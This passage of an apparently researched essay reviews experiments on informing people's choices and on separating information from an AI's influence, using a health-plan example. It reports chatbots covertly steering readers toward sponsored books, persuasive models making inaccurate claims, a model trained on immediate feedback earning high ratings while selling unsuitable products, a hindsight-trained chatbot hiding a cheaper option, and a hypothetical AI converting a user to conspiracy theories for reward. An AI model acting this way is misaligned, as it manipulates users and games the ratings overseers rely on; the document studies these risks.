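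The second experiment took place in four branches of a large home-improvement chain in Boston, New York and Washington. Research assistants surveyed 1,087 shoppers on an iPad and showed half of them the running costs of each type of bulb, calculated for the wattage, number of bulbs and hours of use each shopper had in mind. This added about three minutes to the conversation. A random half of the shoppers also got an extra 20% off CFLs through the iPad, and the researchers used the coupons to see what each person bought.

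This time the information had no significant effect on the CFL's market share. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.4 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −5.0 to 5.8. The discount, worth about 63 cents a bulb, raised the share by about 10 points, so some shoppers had not made up their minds before they arrived.

There are several possible explanations. The stores already had displays about energy use, so the control group may have known as much as the treated shoppers. Shoppers also had to remember the figures while looking through hundreds of packages, and they took no quiz. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but they matter to an assistant. A user who sees two yearly totals directly above the question "A or B?" is in much the same position as the online participants, while one who hears the totals and then opens a website with 60 plans is closer to the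 shoppers.

The store experiment also couldn't show which individuals changed their choice, because each shopper bought bulbs only once. Suppose 50 of 100 shoppers would have bought CFLs, and information moves 15 people towards them and 15 away. The market share stays at 50%, although 30 people have changed their choice. Allcott and Taubinsky prove that people's valuations can change a lot without any change in market share. In the online data, when prices were nearly equal, information had about the same effect on sales as a 94-cent price cut. Yet the people who were close to switching at those prices had raised their valuations by $2.11 on average. An assistant needs to estimate individual changes, which a comparison of total sales can miss.

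### The pure nudge assumption

Allcott and Taubinsky treat the second choice as the informed one because they assume that their treatment is a "pure nudge", one that informs everyone fully, draws their attention to running costs and does nothing else. Let v be how much more the CFL is really worth to a person than the incandescents, and let b be the amount by which they undervalue it through ignorance or inattention. Their first choice reflects v − b. A pure nudge removes b, so their second choice reflects v, and the change in their valuation equals b. Someone whose valuation rises from $1 to $4 had been undervaluing the CFL by $3.

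They call this assumption "perhaps the greatest weakness of this approach" and treat it as only a useful approximation. The experiment measures how much valuations changed, but it can't show that correcting a mistake was the only cause.

The treatment may have been too weak, because many people apparently did not retain the savings figure. In a survey at the end, only about 30% of the informed group put the CFL's savings on electricity between $36 and $40, although 89% had shown they read the screen by typing "$40" in a quiz earlier in the session. (The exact answer was $36, because the other $4 came from buying fewer bulbs.) The information effect was 34% larger among the people who got this right.

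The treatment may also have done more than inform people, for example if they chose CFLs to please the researchers. To test this, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some participants about the CFL's drawbacks, which are that it contains mercury and is slow to warm up. These participants had less reason to think the researchers wanted them to choose the CFL, yet the treatment affected them about as much. A wish to please is therefore a less likely explanation, but it usually takes more than one such test to separate the effect of information from the influence of whoever provides it.

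People can also keep making some mistakes after they get good information. They pay for electricity in small amounts over many years, and they may give these payments too little weight even when someone has added them up. One sign of this is that, after the treatment, an unusually large number of people valued the two packages almost equally. If they had all fully counted a $40 saving, each would have needed a dislike of CFLs worth almost exactly $40 to cancel it out.

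Whether banning incandescents would help buyers depends on how one interprets these people's second choices. If the choices are correct, a ban makes buyers worse off by $0.44 per package on average, because the people who still want incandescents lose more than the others gain. If the nearly indifferent group is still making a mistake, a rough calculation gives an average gain of $1.22 instead. The same problem arises when the health plan user sees both yearly totals and still chooses A, because the choice alone doesn't show whether they took in the totals.

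### Who asks for information?

In the lightbulb experiments, the researchers decided who would receive the information. An assistant often leaves that decision to the user, who can ask for more detail. This works well only if the people who would gain most from the information are the ones who ask.

In *Do Consumers Acquire Information Optimally?*, La Nauze and Myers (2023) had 1,902 US adults choose between 12 LED bulbs and 24 less efficient halogen bulbs at 17 different price differences. Before choosing again, participants stated how much they would pay to see the bulbs' running costs, or how much they would have to be paid to look. The computer drew a price at random and showed the information to those who had accepted that price, 1,435 people in all. One participant in ten received the bulbs they had chosen and the money left over.

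This design gives the value of the information in dollars for each person. If the information doesn't change the person's choice, it is worth nothing to them here. If it does, its value is

V = W − (price of new choice − price of old choice)

where W is how much more the person, once informed, values the new choice than the old one. Suppose someone values the LED package at $5 more than the halogens before seeing the costs and at $25 more afterwards.

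| Extra price of the LEDs | Choice before | Choice after | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | LED | LED | $0 |
| $10 | Halogen | LED | $15 |
| $20 | Halogen | LED | $5 |
| $30 | Halogen | Halogen | $0 |

La Nauze and Myers averaged this value over all 17 price gaps. The information was worth $8.36 per person on average, though it was worth nothing to about a third of people. People willing to pay a dollar more for it gained only four cents more from it on average, whereas they would have gained a dollar more if people judged its value well. People who would have paid nothing for it still gained about $7.50.

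Accounting for the effort of reading about electricity, which could be a reasonable ground for turning down useful information, made almost no difference to the results. La Nauze and Myers measured that effort by asking how much people would want to be paid to read similar figures about obsolete bulbs, which could not help them choose. Mistaken beliefs about running costs didn't explain the pattern either. But people who preferred halogens at the start were more likely to undervalue the information, and people who were surer of their beliefs would pay more for it. La Nauze and Myers propose that some people look for information when they expect it to confirm what they already prefer, though their evidence is only suggestive.

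So an assistant that informs only on request will often inform the wrong people. The user who has settled on plan A may not ask what its deductible would cost them, and their silence is weak evidence that they have nothing to learn. The assistant would do better to estimate the benefit of telling them itself, much as it would estimate the value of a question. This user can read about the $4,000 in a few seconds, and doing so is worth up to $2,060 to them if it changes their choice.

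An assistant already has the user's attention and can put the yearly totals in its first reply, but governments have to get people to look first. La Nauze and Myers calculated that paying people about $9 to view the running costs would do 43% more good than the best subsidy on LED bulbs. In 2023 the Australian state of Victoria offered households $250 to compare electricity plans on its website.

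### The information-and-choice questionnaire

The case for and against nuclear power is too long to fit on a screen, unlike a single fact about lightbulbs. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, De Ridder and Saris, 1992) describes a questionnaire that gives people the options in a decision, the consequences of each option, and a procedure for working through them. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* traces the questionnaire's origin to a study of how the Dutch wanted to generate their electricity, and stresses that the questionnaire is also meant to guide how people use the information.

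Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire* explains that respondents have to evaluate each advantage and disadvantage before they choose. Researchers therefore learn something about their reasons as well as their choice. An assistant could ask users to do the same. If the health plan user rated "$120 more every month" as a small drawback and "up to $6,000 in bills" as a very serious one, but then chose A, the assistant would have a good reason to ask about the mismatch before accepting the choice.

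Such questionnaires are most useful on subjects that few people have thought about, because when people have no settled first choice, the one they make once informed may be the only one worth recording. One such subject is carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere by burying it. CATO2's *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, a report from a Dutch research programme, notes that uninformed opinions on the subject are unstable and do not predict later ones.

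De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009) had a representative sample of 995 Dutch people work through information on six versions of CO2 capture and storage for *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*. The results suggested that informed people would probably accept large-scale use of the technology. *Informed and uninformed public opinions on CO2-capture and storage technologies* reports that, for comparison, the researchers gave 327 people an ordinary questionnaire without the information. Comparing two separate samples can show how information shifts opinion across a population, but not which individuals would have changed their minds.

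Experts decided what the respondents needed to know. Their selection matters a great deal because respondents who receive different information in such a questionnaire make different choices.

The questionnaire can also serve as a decision aid, a tool that sets out the options and their consequences for someone facing a real decision. Doctors use decision aids to help patients choose between treatments. *Helping citizens decide in referendums* (2009) reports that the questionnaire helped voters make more consistent decisions. But a voter who misunderstands a consequence can rate it wrongly and still choose consistently with that rating. Vlek criticized the method early on in *Keuze-enquête met informatiebeoordeling*, arguing that its developers had defended it with faulty arguments and overlooked relevant facts. Vlek wanted further experiments on its crucial assumptions.

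### Deliberative polls

People often make up their minds by talking to others, which a questionnaire leaves out. A deliberative poll adds discussion between the two surveys. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, analysed three polls held on an online platform developed at Stanford, which run as follows:

1. Participants answer a survey before seeing any material, rating each proposal from 0 to 10 or choosing "no opinion".
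2. They read a balanced briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. The platform assigns them at random to groups of about 5 to 12. An automated moderator runs a queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds.
4. Each group writes and ranks questions, which a panel of experts answers in a session for everyone.
5. Participants answer the survey again.

In two of the polls, a randomly assigned control group answered both surveys and did nothing in between. The 2022 poll, on safety and governance in virtual worlds, had 6,342 participants and 6,101 controls in 32 countries. The 2023 poll, on generative AI, had 1,529 participants and 1,094 controls.

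Goyal and colleagues wanted to know whether discussion changed who agreed with whom. If everyone moves two points towards a proposal, the average changes but the most sceptical person is still the most sceptical. To detect reordering they used Kendall's τ, which compares every possible pair of people:

τ = share of pairs in the same order in both surveys − share of pairs in reversed order

A τ of 1 means that nobody changed places, and a τ of 0 means that the order in the first survey doesn't help predict the order in the second. For the typical question in 2022, τ was 0.248 among people who deliberated and 0.296 among the controls. It was lower in the deliberating group on 69 of the 71 questions, so the effect is very consistent, though small. These values of τ imply that about 38% of pairs changed order after deliberation, compared with 35% without it. In 2023 the figures were about 34%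 and 31%.

So most of the reordering would probably have happened anyway, and the control group can't show which participants changed their answers because of something they learned.

Deliberation sometimes increased disagreement. In 2022 the spread of opinions grew on 28 of the 71 questions among participants, but on only two among the controls. Participants also became more willing to take a position. Their "no opinion" answers fell from 7.3% to 3.3%, while the controls' fell from 9.4% to 7.6%.

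The third poll had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues linked its discussion transcripts to the survey answers. The 617 participants, from 38 US colleges and universities, discussed political, climate and economic reforms. Language models rated 6,232 of their statements for how far each supported the proposal, how well it was justified and how new its ideas were. Where a group's average support rating was one point higher on a scale from 0 to 2, opinions moved 1.6 points further towards the proposal on the scale from 0 to 10. The difference was 1.2 points even among participants who had said nothing on the topic. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their views with examples and anecdotes, but the novelty of their ideas made no detectable difference.

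These are correlations, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them. But if the discussion changed opinions, a participant's "informed" opinion depended partly on which group the platform had put them in. Someone who wants to know what a person would choose after deliberation also has to specify who else takes part in the discussion.

### Showing people that their choices conflict

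Harsanyi's informed chooser knows the facts and reasons carefully. Researchers can encourage careful reasoning by showing people that two of their choices conflict and inviting them to reconsider, without telling them anything new about the world.

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) studied this question in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* with 596 Cornell University students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Some choices were the same gamble described in two ways. For example, a student might choose between a safer and a riskier investment whose outcomes depended on two chance events in a row, and later between the same two investments with the overall odds worked out. Among students who took part in both sessions, 26.1% chose differently in the two versions.

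The researchers then put both answers on one screen and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. Students could change one, both or neither. As a placebo, about half the screens showed two answers that already agreed. Students revised 46.0% of the conflicting choices and 1.9% of the placebo ones. By the end of the second session, two to four weeks after the first, conflicts between different descriptions of the same gamble had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%.

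The low placebo rate shows that students weren't changing their answers just because someone had asked. But the question may still have made conflict look like an error, which Benjamin and colleagues regard as the main limitation of their method.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) reduces this problem by first asking people which rules they want their choices to follow. One rule was transitivity: if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C. People could let a rule make some of their choices between gambles for real money. They accepted the standard rules about 85% of the time, but accepted deliberately absurd versions, such as choosing C over A in the same case, only about 10% of the time.

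The participants then made their own choices, which often broke the rules they had accepted. When shown these conflicts, they changed the choice to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in 13%. In more than a third of cases they left the conflict as it was. Anyone using this method to find a person's informed choice has to decide how to interpret these unresolved conflicts, because the person may have had a good reason for leaving them, failed to see them or not cared.

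A later reanalysis, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), weakens the general conclusion. It examined the six standard rules separately. People revised their choices to fit the standard rule significantly more often than to fit its absurd opposite for only two rules: transitivity, and the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B alone. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be so complicated that people don't recognise a violation when they see one.

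Their account of the original data also shows how strongly people can want to be consistent. When people resolved a conflict between their choice and an absurd rule they had accepted, 36% of the time they changed the choice to obey the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this type as involving some "education" or "preaching". An assistant that tells a user "You said you wanted the least money over the year, but you picked A" should make it just as easy to correct the stated goal as to change the plan.

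### Using the results for other people

Informing people and letting them choose again is the only way to estimate an informed choice by observing a real revised choice. But the revised choice reflects only the information they were given.

The method also takes time. The online lightbulb participants spent a median of 2 minutes and 12 seconds on the screen about running costs. At that rate, a user who made 20 requests a day would spend 44 minutes reading one relevant fact about each. Two minutes of reading is well worth it when someone is choosing a health plan, but it is too long for most other requests.

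Developers could instead run the experiment on a sample of people and use the results to estimate everyone else's informed choices. People react so differently that the average effect alone would be a poor guide, but taking their first choices into account improves the estimate. Allcott and Taubinsky report the average effect of the information separately for people who started from different valuations. Adding a starting valuation to the average effect for that group gives a rough estimate of how similar people would value the option if they were informed.

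| First valuation of the CFL compared with the incandescents | Average effect of the information | Estimated informed valuation |
|---|---|---|
| −$0.50 | +$2.11 | +$1.61 |
| −$1.50 | +$2.16 | +$0.66 |
| −$2.50 | +$3.41 | +$0.91 |
| −$7.00 | +$1.77 | −$5.23 |

At equal prices, everyone in the table initially chooses incandescents. The estimates suggest that a typical person in the first three rows would choose the CFL if informed, while a typical person in the last row would not. An assistant could apply these estimates to a new user without first informing that user. But they would be wrong for anyone who reacts differently from the average person with the same starting point, and the store results suggest that they may not hold outside the setting where the researchers measured them.

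## How can the effect of information be told apart from the AI's influence?

An assistant that informs a user also decides what to mention, in what order and in what tone. The user's revised choice may depend on those decisions as much as on the facts. In the lightbulb experiments, everyone in the treatment group saw the same screens, and the researchers assumed that the screens only informed them. That assumption is harder to defend for an assistant, which writes a new briefing for each user.

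Suppose the health plan user's medicine has a list price of $4,000, but the manufacturer charges only $1,500 to patients it accepts into a discount programme. The assistant could give either of these briefings:

- "Your medicine has a list price of $4,000. At that price you would pay $5,200 over the year on plan A and $3,140 on plan B."
- "The manufacturer of your medicine has a discount programme that charges $1,500. At that price you would pay $2,700 over the year on plan A and $3,140 on plan B."

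A user who wants to spend as little as possible will probably take B after the first briefing and A after the second. A fact-checker would pass both briefings, since every sentence in them is true. A fuller briefing would give both prices and the chance of getting the discount, and A would have the lower expected cost only if that chance were above about 82%. But if the user sees just one briefing, the record will show only that they received accurate information and then chose, not that the other briefing would probably have changed their choice.

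### How far an AI can move a choice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured this kind of influence on shoppers. In the study, 2,012 regular ebook readers each picked one book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The computer randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better than the others on average, and readers choosing on merit would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

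| How the sponsored books were promoted | Readers who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

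The detection score is the share of the books a reader named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed nothing scored zero. The labels helped readers spot the promotion, but the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

The chatbots seldom made things up. The two behaviors most closely linked to users choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Salvi and colleagues didn't assign these behaviors at random, so the link may not be causal, but it is consistent with the two health plan briefings. An assistant could steer a user away from plan A by describing that plan in one dull line.

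Facts also persuade people in political conversations with an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control group. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, more than any other strategy tested, including appeals to the listener's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

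Checking whether the AI argued with facts isn't enough to separate information from influence, because its factual claims may be wrong. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on facts, and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

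Falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a by-product of producing so many claims. It is mildly encouraging that an assistant would lose little persuasive force by being honest, but this also means an honest assistant can still be very persuasive.

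A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that quantity matters. It compared AI systems with people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters. It also wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

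In all of these experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade in at least the conditions with large effects. An assistant that is only trying to inform will probably have less influence. As *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out, earlier persuasion research dealt mostly with public policy and used mostly American and British participants, so the size of the effect on a choice of insurance is unknown.

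### People defend choices they did not make

Asking the user may not settle whether the choice is theirs, even if they stand by plan B and can explain why.

*Preference Change through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes experiments that make this doubtful. Participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for choosing that face. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

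The swap also affected later choices. When participants saw the same pairs again, they picked their original choice 93% of the time if the faces had not been swapped, but only 56% of the time if they had. In a supermarket version with jam and tea, shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps, though some flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

The effect extends to opinions that people hold strongly. Shortly before the 2010 Swedish election, the researchers asked people in the street how they intended to vote and had them respond to 12 statements on campaign issues. They secretly altered the responses to favour the opposing coalition, then asked participants to justify the answers. Participants noticed only about a fifth of the alterations, and 91% ended up with an overall score that favoured the opposing coalition. When asked again how they would vote, 10% had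 switched coalitions and another 22% had gone from firm support to undecided, although nobody had given them any arguments for the other side.

An assistant rarely replaces a user's choice with a different one, but it may well summarise the choice. If it writes "So you'd like the security of plan B" to someone who was still undecided, the user may accept the summary, find reasons for it and prefer B from then on. Their explanation would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that the price of the medicine had produced the choice.

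Salvi and colleagues found a similar result when they let readers keep their book or take $1 instead. Readers whom a chatbot had steered kept their books about as often as readers who had used a search engine, so being content with a choice is weak evidence about whether steering led to it.

### Preferences that an AI can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. In the usual model of a learning AI, a fixed reward function scores each action. Carroll and colleagues let the score depend on the person's state of mind θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the AI's actions change θ. Their definition of influence compares what happens with the AI to what would have happened without it:

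a policy π influences the person if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI does nothing)

Telling the user about a $4,000 medicine counts as influence under this definition, because it changes their beliefs. So does frightening them with stories about bankruptcy. The definition doesn't distinguish good changes in the user's mind from bad ones.

Carroll and colleagues argue that it may be impossible to tell the two apart by mathematics alone. In their main example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob now objects and scores this at −100, but once converted he would score each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him if it looks three or more steps ahead, since −100 + 100 + 100 is a gain. Converting him seems plainly wrong. But many people would approve if the AI were instead introducing Bob to exercise,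 which he dreaded and then came to love, even though the scores could be exactly the same.

The AI's designer therefore has to decide which of Bob's states of mind to use when judging the outcome. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and find a fault in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
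| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may lock them into their first views |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help them do better than that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with influence forbidden | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
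| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, remains |
| Privileged reward | One state of mind chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often only inaction satisfies them all |

Aiming for what the user would choose if informed is a version of the privileged reward in which the well-informed user is the judge, but someone still has to choose what that user knows.

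ParetoUD, the cautious option, allows the AI to act only if every possible version of the person would be at least as well off, by that version's own standards, as if the AI had done nothing. This would rule out converting Bob. It might also rule out telling users useful truths, because a user who wrongly believes that A is cheaper would regard being moved to B as a loss.

The final-reward row matters most in practice. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to final reward because raters judge a response after reading it, and by then it may have flattered or misled them.

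### Rating the advice after seeing the outcome

One remedy is to delay the rating until the person knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed an easy way to do this, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates the outcome and the rater sees it before giving a score.

Their argument rests on two ways to value a piece of advice. Let s be the state of the world, z the user's state of mind after the conversation and θ what the user wants. (Here θ covers only wants, and stays fixed.) If EU(s, z; θ) is the expected value of what follows when the user acts, then

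foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ) over the states s that the user believes likely

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ) over the states s that the simulator considers likely

The AI can change the user's beliefs by talking, so it can raise the foresight value without helping the user. If an assistant persuades the health plan user that they have only a 10% chance of needing the $4,000 medicine, the user expects plan A to cost $1,600 over the year and gives the assistant a high rating. If the user is in fact certain to need the medicine, plan A will cost $5,200. An immediate rating rewards the overly optimistic prediction, and training on many such ratings teaches the model to make such predictions more often.

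With hindsight, the user sees the $5,200 before rating the advice. The simulator can be wrong about the cost, but its mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said, provided that nobody shows it the conversation. Suppose a television lacks 8K resolution, but one time in five the simulator wrongly reports that the television has it. A chatbot that lies about the resolution would get a good immediate rating every time, but with hindsight four out of five customers would be disappointed. The chatbot could improve its hindsight ratings by recommending a television that does have 8K, but not by lying more confidently.

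Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. Each customer had one requirement, such as 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. Only the chatbot could see all the products' features. Buying a product that didn't meet the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

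The results below are for Llama-2-7B, a small open model, after one common type of reinforcement learning. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The model trained on immediate feedback received nearly perfect ratings but usually sold customers the wrong product. Training with hindsight feedback left customers less satisfied but better off. The small model's simulations were less accurate but still produced most of the improvement, which supports the claim that the method works with an imperfect simulator. Results were similar for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, where training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered the true score,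 while training with hindsight feedback raised the true score.

In these experiments, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers, simulated the outcomes in the main tests and gave the feedback, with 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice. Liang and colleagues checked the model against people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and it preferred the same shop as the majority in all ten. This is reassuring, but a model that agreed with people only 75% of the time would still match them in all ten scenarios about 6% of the time.

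They also tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated the advice before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart until they saw what they had bought. This is the best evidence for the method, but the researchers could calculate a true score because they had assigned each person a requirement, which nobody does for real users.

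In one failure that is particularly relevant to the two health plan briefings, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B had them for $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only A did. The customer bought A and later learned that it met the requirement, but not that B would have too. In this version of the method, customers found out only about the product they had bought, so the chatbot could still get good ratings by hiding the alternatives. Liang and colleagues also tried showing raters the full information, which brought ratings and true scores closer together. For a health plan, this would mean showing the user the yearly cost of both the plan they chose and the one they turned down.

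Hindsight also doesn't correct for changed wants, because θ is the same in both formulas. If the assistant has taught a healthy user to dread surprise bills, the user may still give plan B the top rating after a year without any.

### Using a deliberative poll as the standard

Another approach compares an AI's influence with that of a process people already trust. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as the comparison. They argue that if conversations with an AI move opinion in the same direction as the polls did, that is some reason to think the AI's influence is benign.

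One study used 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated some of these proposals from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models, and rated the proposals again. The models, which included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were not told to persuade. A randomly chosen quarter of participants served as a control group and talked about travel instead.

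Where the polls had raised average support for a proposal, conversations about it tended to raise it too. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01), and the control group showed no sign of it. Individual ratings moved by about 0.9 points on the political questions and 1.3 on the chatbot questions, though some of that movement would have happened without a conversation.

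But the spread of opinion shrank by 0.13 points in the polls and grew by about 0.1 after the conversations with AI. The polls also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which a stranger from the other party is less likely to do.

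A deliberative poll is also a debatable standard. Experts decide what goes into the briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no expert can do this from a neutral standpoint. They add that the method comes from a Western liberal tradition, that its results go out of date, and that an AI might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. An AI that told people something the briefing had left out would look worse when judged against the poll. The polls also contain social influence, since Goyal and colleagues found that participants' opinions followed the views of their own discussion group.

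The comparison is also between averages. Two models could both raise support by half a point, one by correcting people who had misunderstood the proposal and the other by flattering people who had understood it. For a personal decision, such as choosing a health plan, there is no poll to compare with.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to fix the material in advance, as the lightbulb researchers did. The assistant then can't adjust its case when the user hesitates, and anyone can inspect what users see. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested part of this idea and found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, so fixing the text does remove some of the AI's influence. But the fixed messages still moved opinion by about 7 points, and giving everyone the same text doesn't make a slanted text fair.

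The evidence is clearer for limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages, which reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. But short messages also carry less information, so the experiment can't show whether the effect fell because the AI gave less information or because it had less influence of other kinds.

An assistant could also present the best case for each option. Deliberative polls do this, but they combine it with discussion and questions to experts, so we can't tell from their results how much the balanced material contributes. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbots were trying to persuade, they wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Giving plans A and B equal space would prevent that imbalance, but it could still mislead the user if one plan costs $2,060 more and the best argument for it is weak.

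A developer could measure the AI's influence directly by comparing several independent briefings. Suppose the developer randomly assigns similar users to two briefings that contain the same facts, and 70% choose B after one but only 40% after the other. The 30-point difference must come from the presentation, since the facts are the same. None of these experiments ran that test on a personal decision. The test would also miss any slant that the briefings share, which could be a serious limitation. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had strikingly similar effects on opinion, even though participants rated the conversations quite differently. The models may all have given fair accounts or all have had the same slant.

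Asking the user again later doesn't separate information from influence either, although the pressure of the conversation should have faded by then. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, but the effect of information can fade and the effect of influence can last. Many of the lightbulb participants forgot facts within a single session, while the preferences that Johansson and colleagues created with a card trick outlasted the trick. An assistant that asks again should probably restate the yearly totals first, so that it isn't just testing the user's memory.

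Finally, the assistant could tell the user how it informed them and ask whether they approve. In the closest test, Salvi and colleagues told readers which books were sponsored and let them choose again between their book and the dollar. Among readers whom a chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, from roughly a third. It hardly changed among those who had used the search engine. So a few people objected once they knew and most did not, but keeping a book rather than taking a dollar doesn't mean preferring it to the books the chatbot had played down. A better test would let readers choose again from the whole catalogue, with full descriptions of every book.

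## What do past choices reveal about an informed choice?

Suppose the health plan user shares their insurance history with the assistant, and they chose plan A three years running. The assistant didn't influence those choices, but the user made all three with the beliefs they held at the time. The record therefore contains three instances of C(I₀), and the assistant still has to infer C(I₁).

### Random-utility models

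Economists usually infer wants from choices with a random-utility model. The model gives each option a value, adds some random noise for moods, slips and anything else the researcher can't see, and assumes that the person picks whichever option then comes out highest. If V(A) and V(B) are the values of the two plans and s is the size of the noise, the usual version gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V(A) − V(B)) / s))

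The researcher looks for the values that make the recorded choices most probable. This method uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which OPEN used for news articles. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes it as the typical model for training language models on human comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces today's training methods directly back to the economist Daniel McFadden's work on such models in the 1970s.

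These models can work well. A model of drivers' preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer people's wants from their behaviour. Drivers generally know what hills and traffic jams are like, so the routes they take are probably a fair guide to those they would take if better informed.

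The health plan user's case differs because V(A) is the value of plan A as the user sees it. Three different users could see the same gap between the plans. In the table, all three will actually need the $4,000 medicine, and the noise s is $500.

| Why the user picks A | Cost of A as they see it | Cost of B as they see it | Chance of picking A | Chance of picking B if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
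| Thinks there is only a 10% chance of needing the medicine | $1,600 | $2,690 | 90% | 98% |
| Never read the deductible and assumes A's is $850 | $2,050 | $3,140 | 90% | 98% |
| Knows all the facts, but a dollar of monthly premium hurts as much as $3.19 of medical bills | $7,830 | $8,920 | 90% | 10% |

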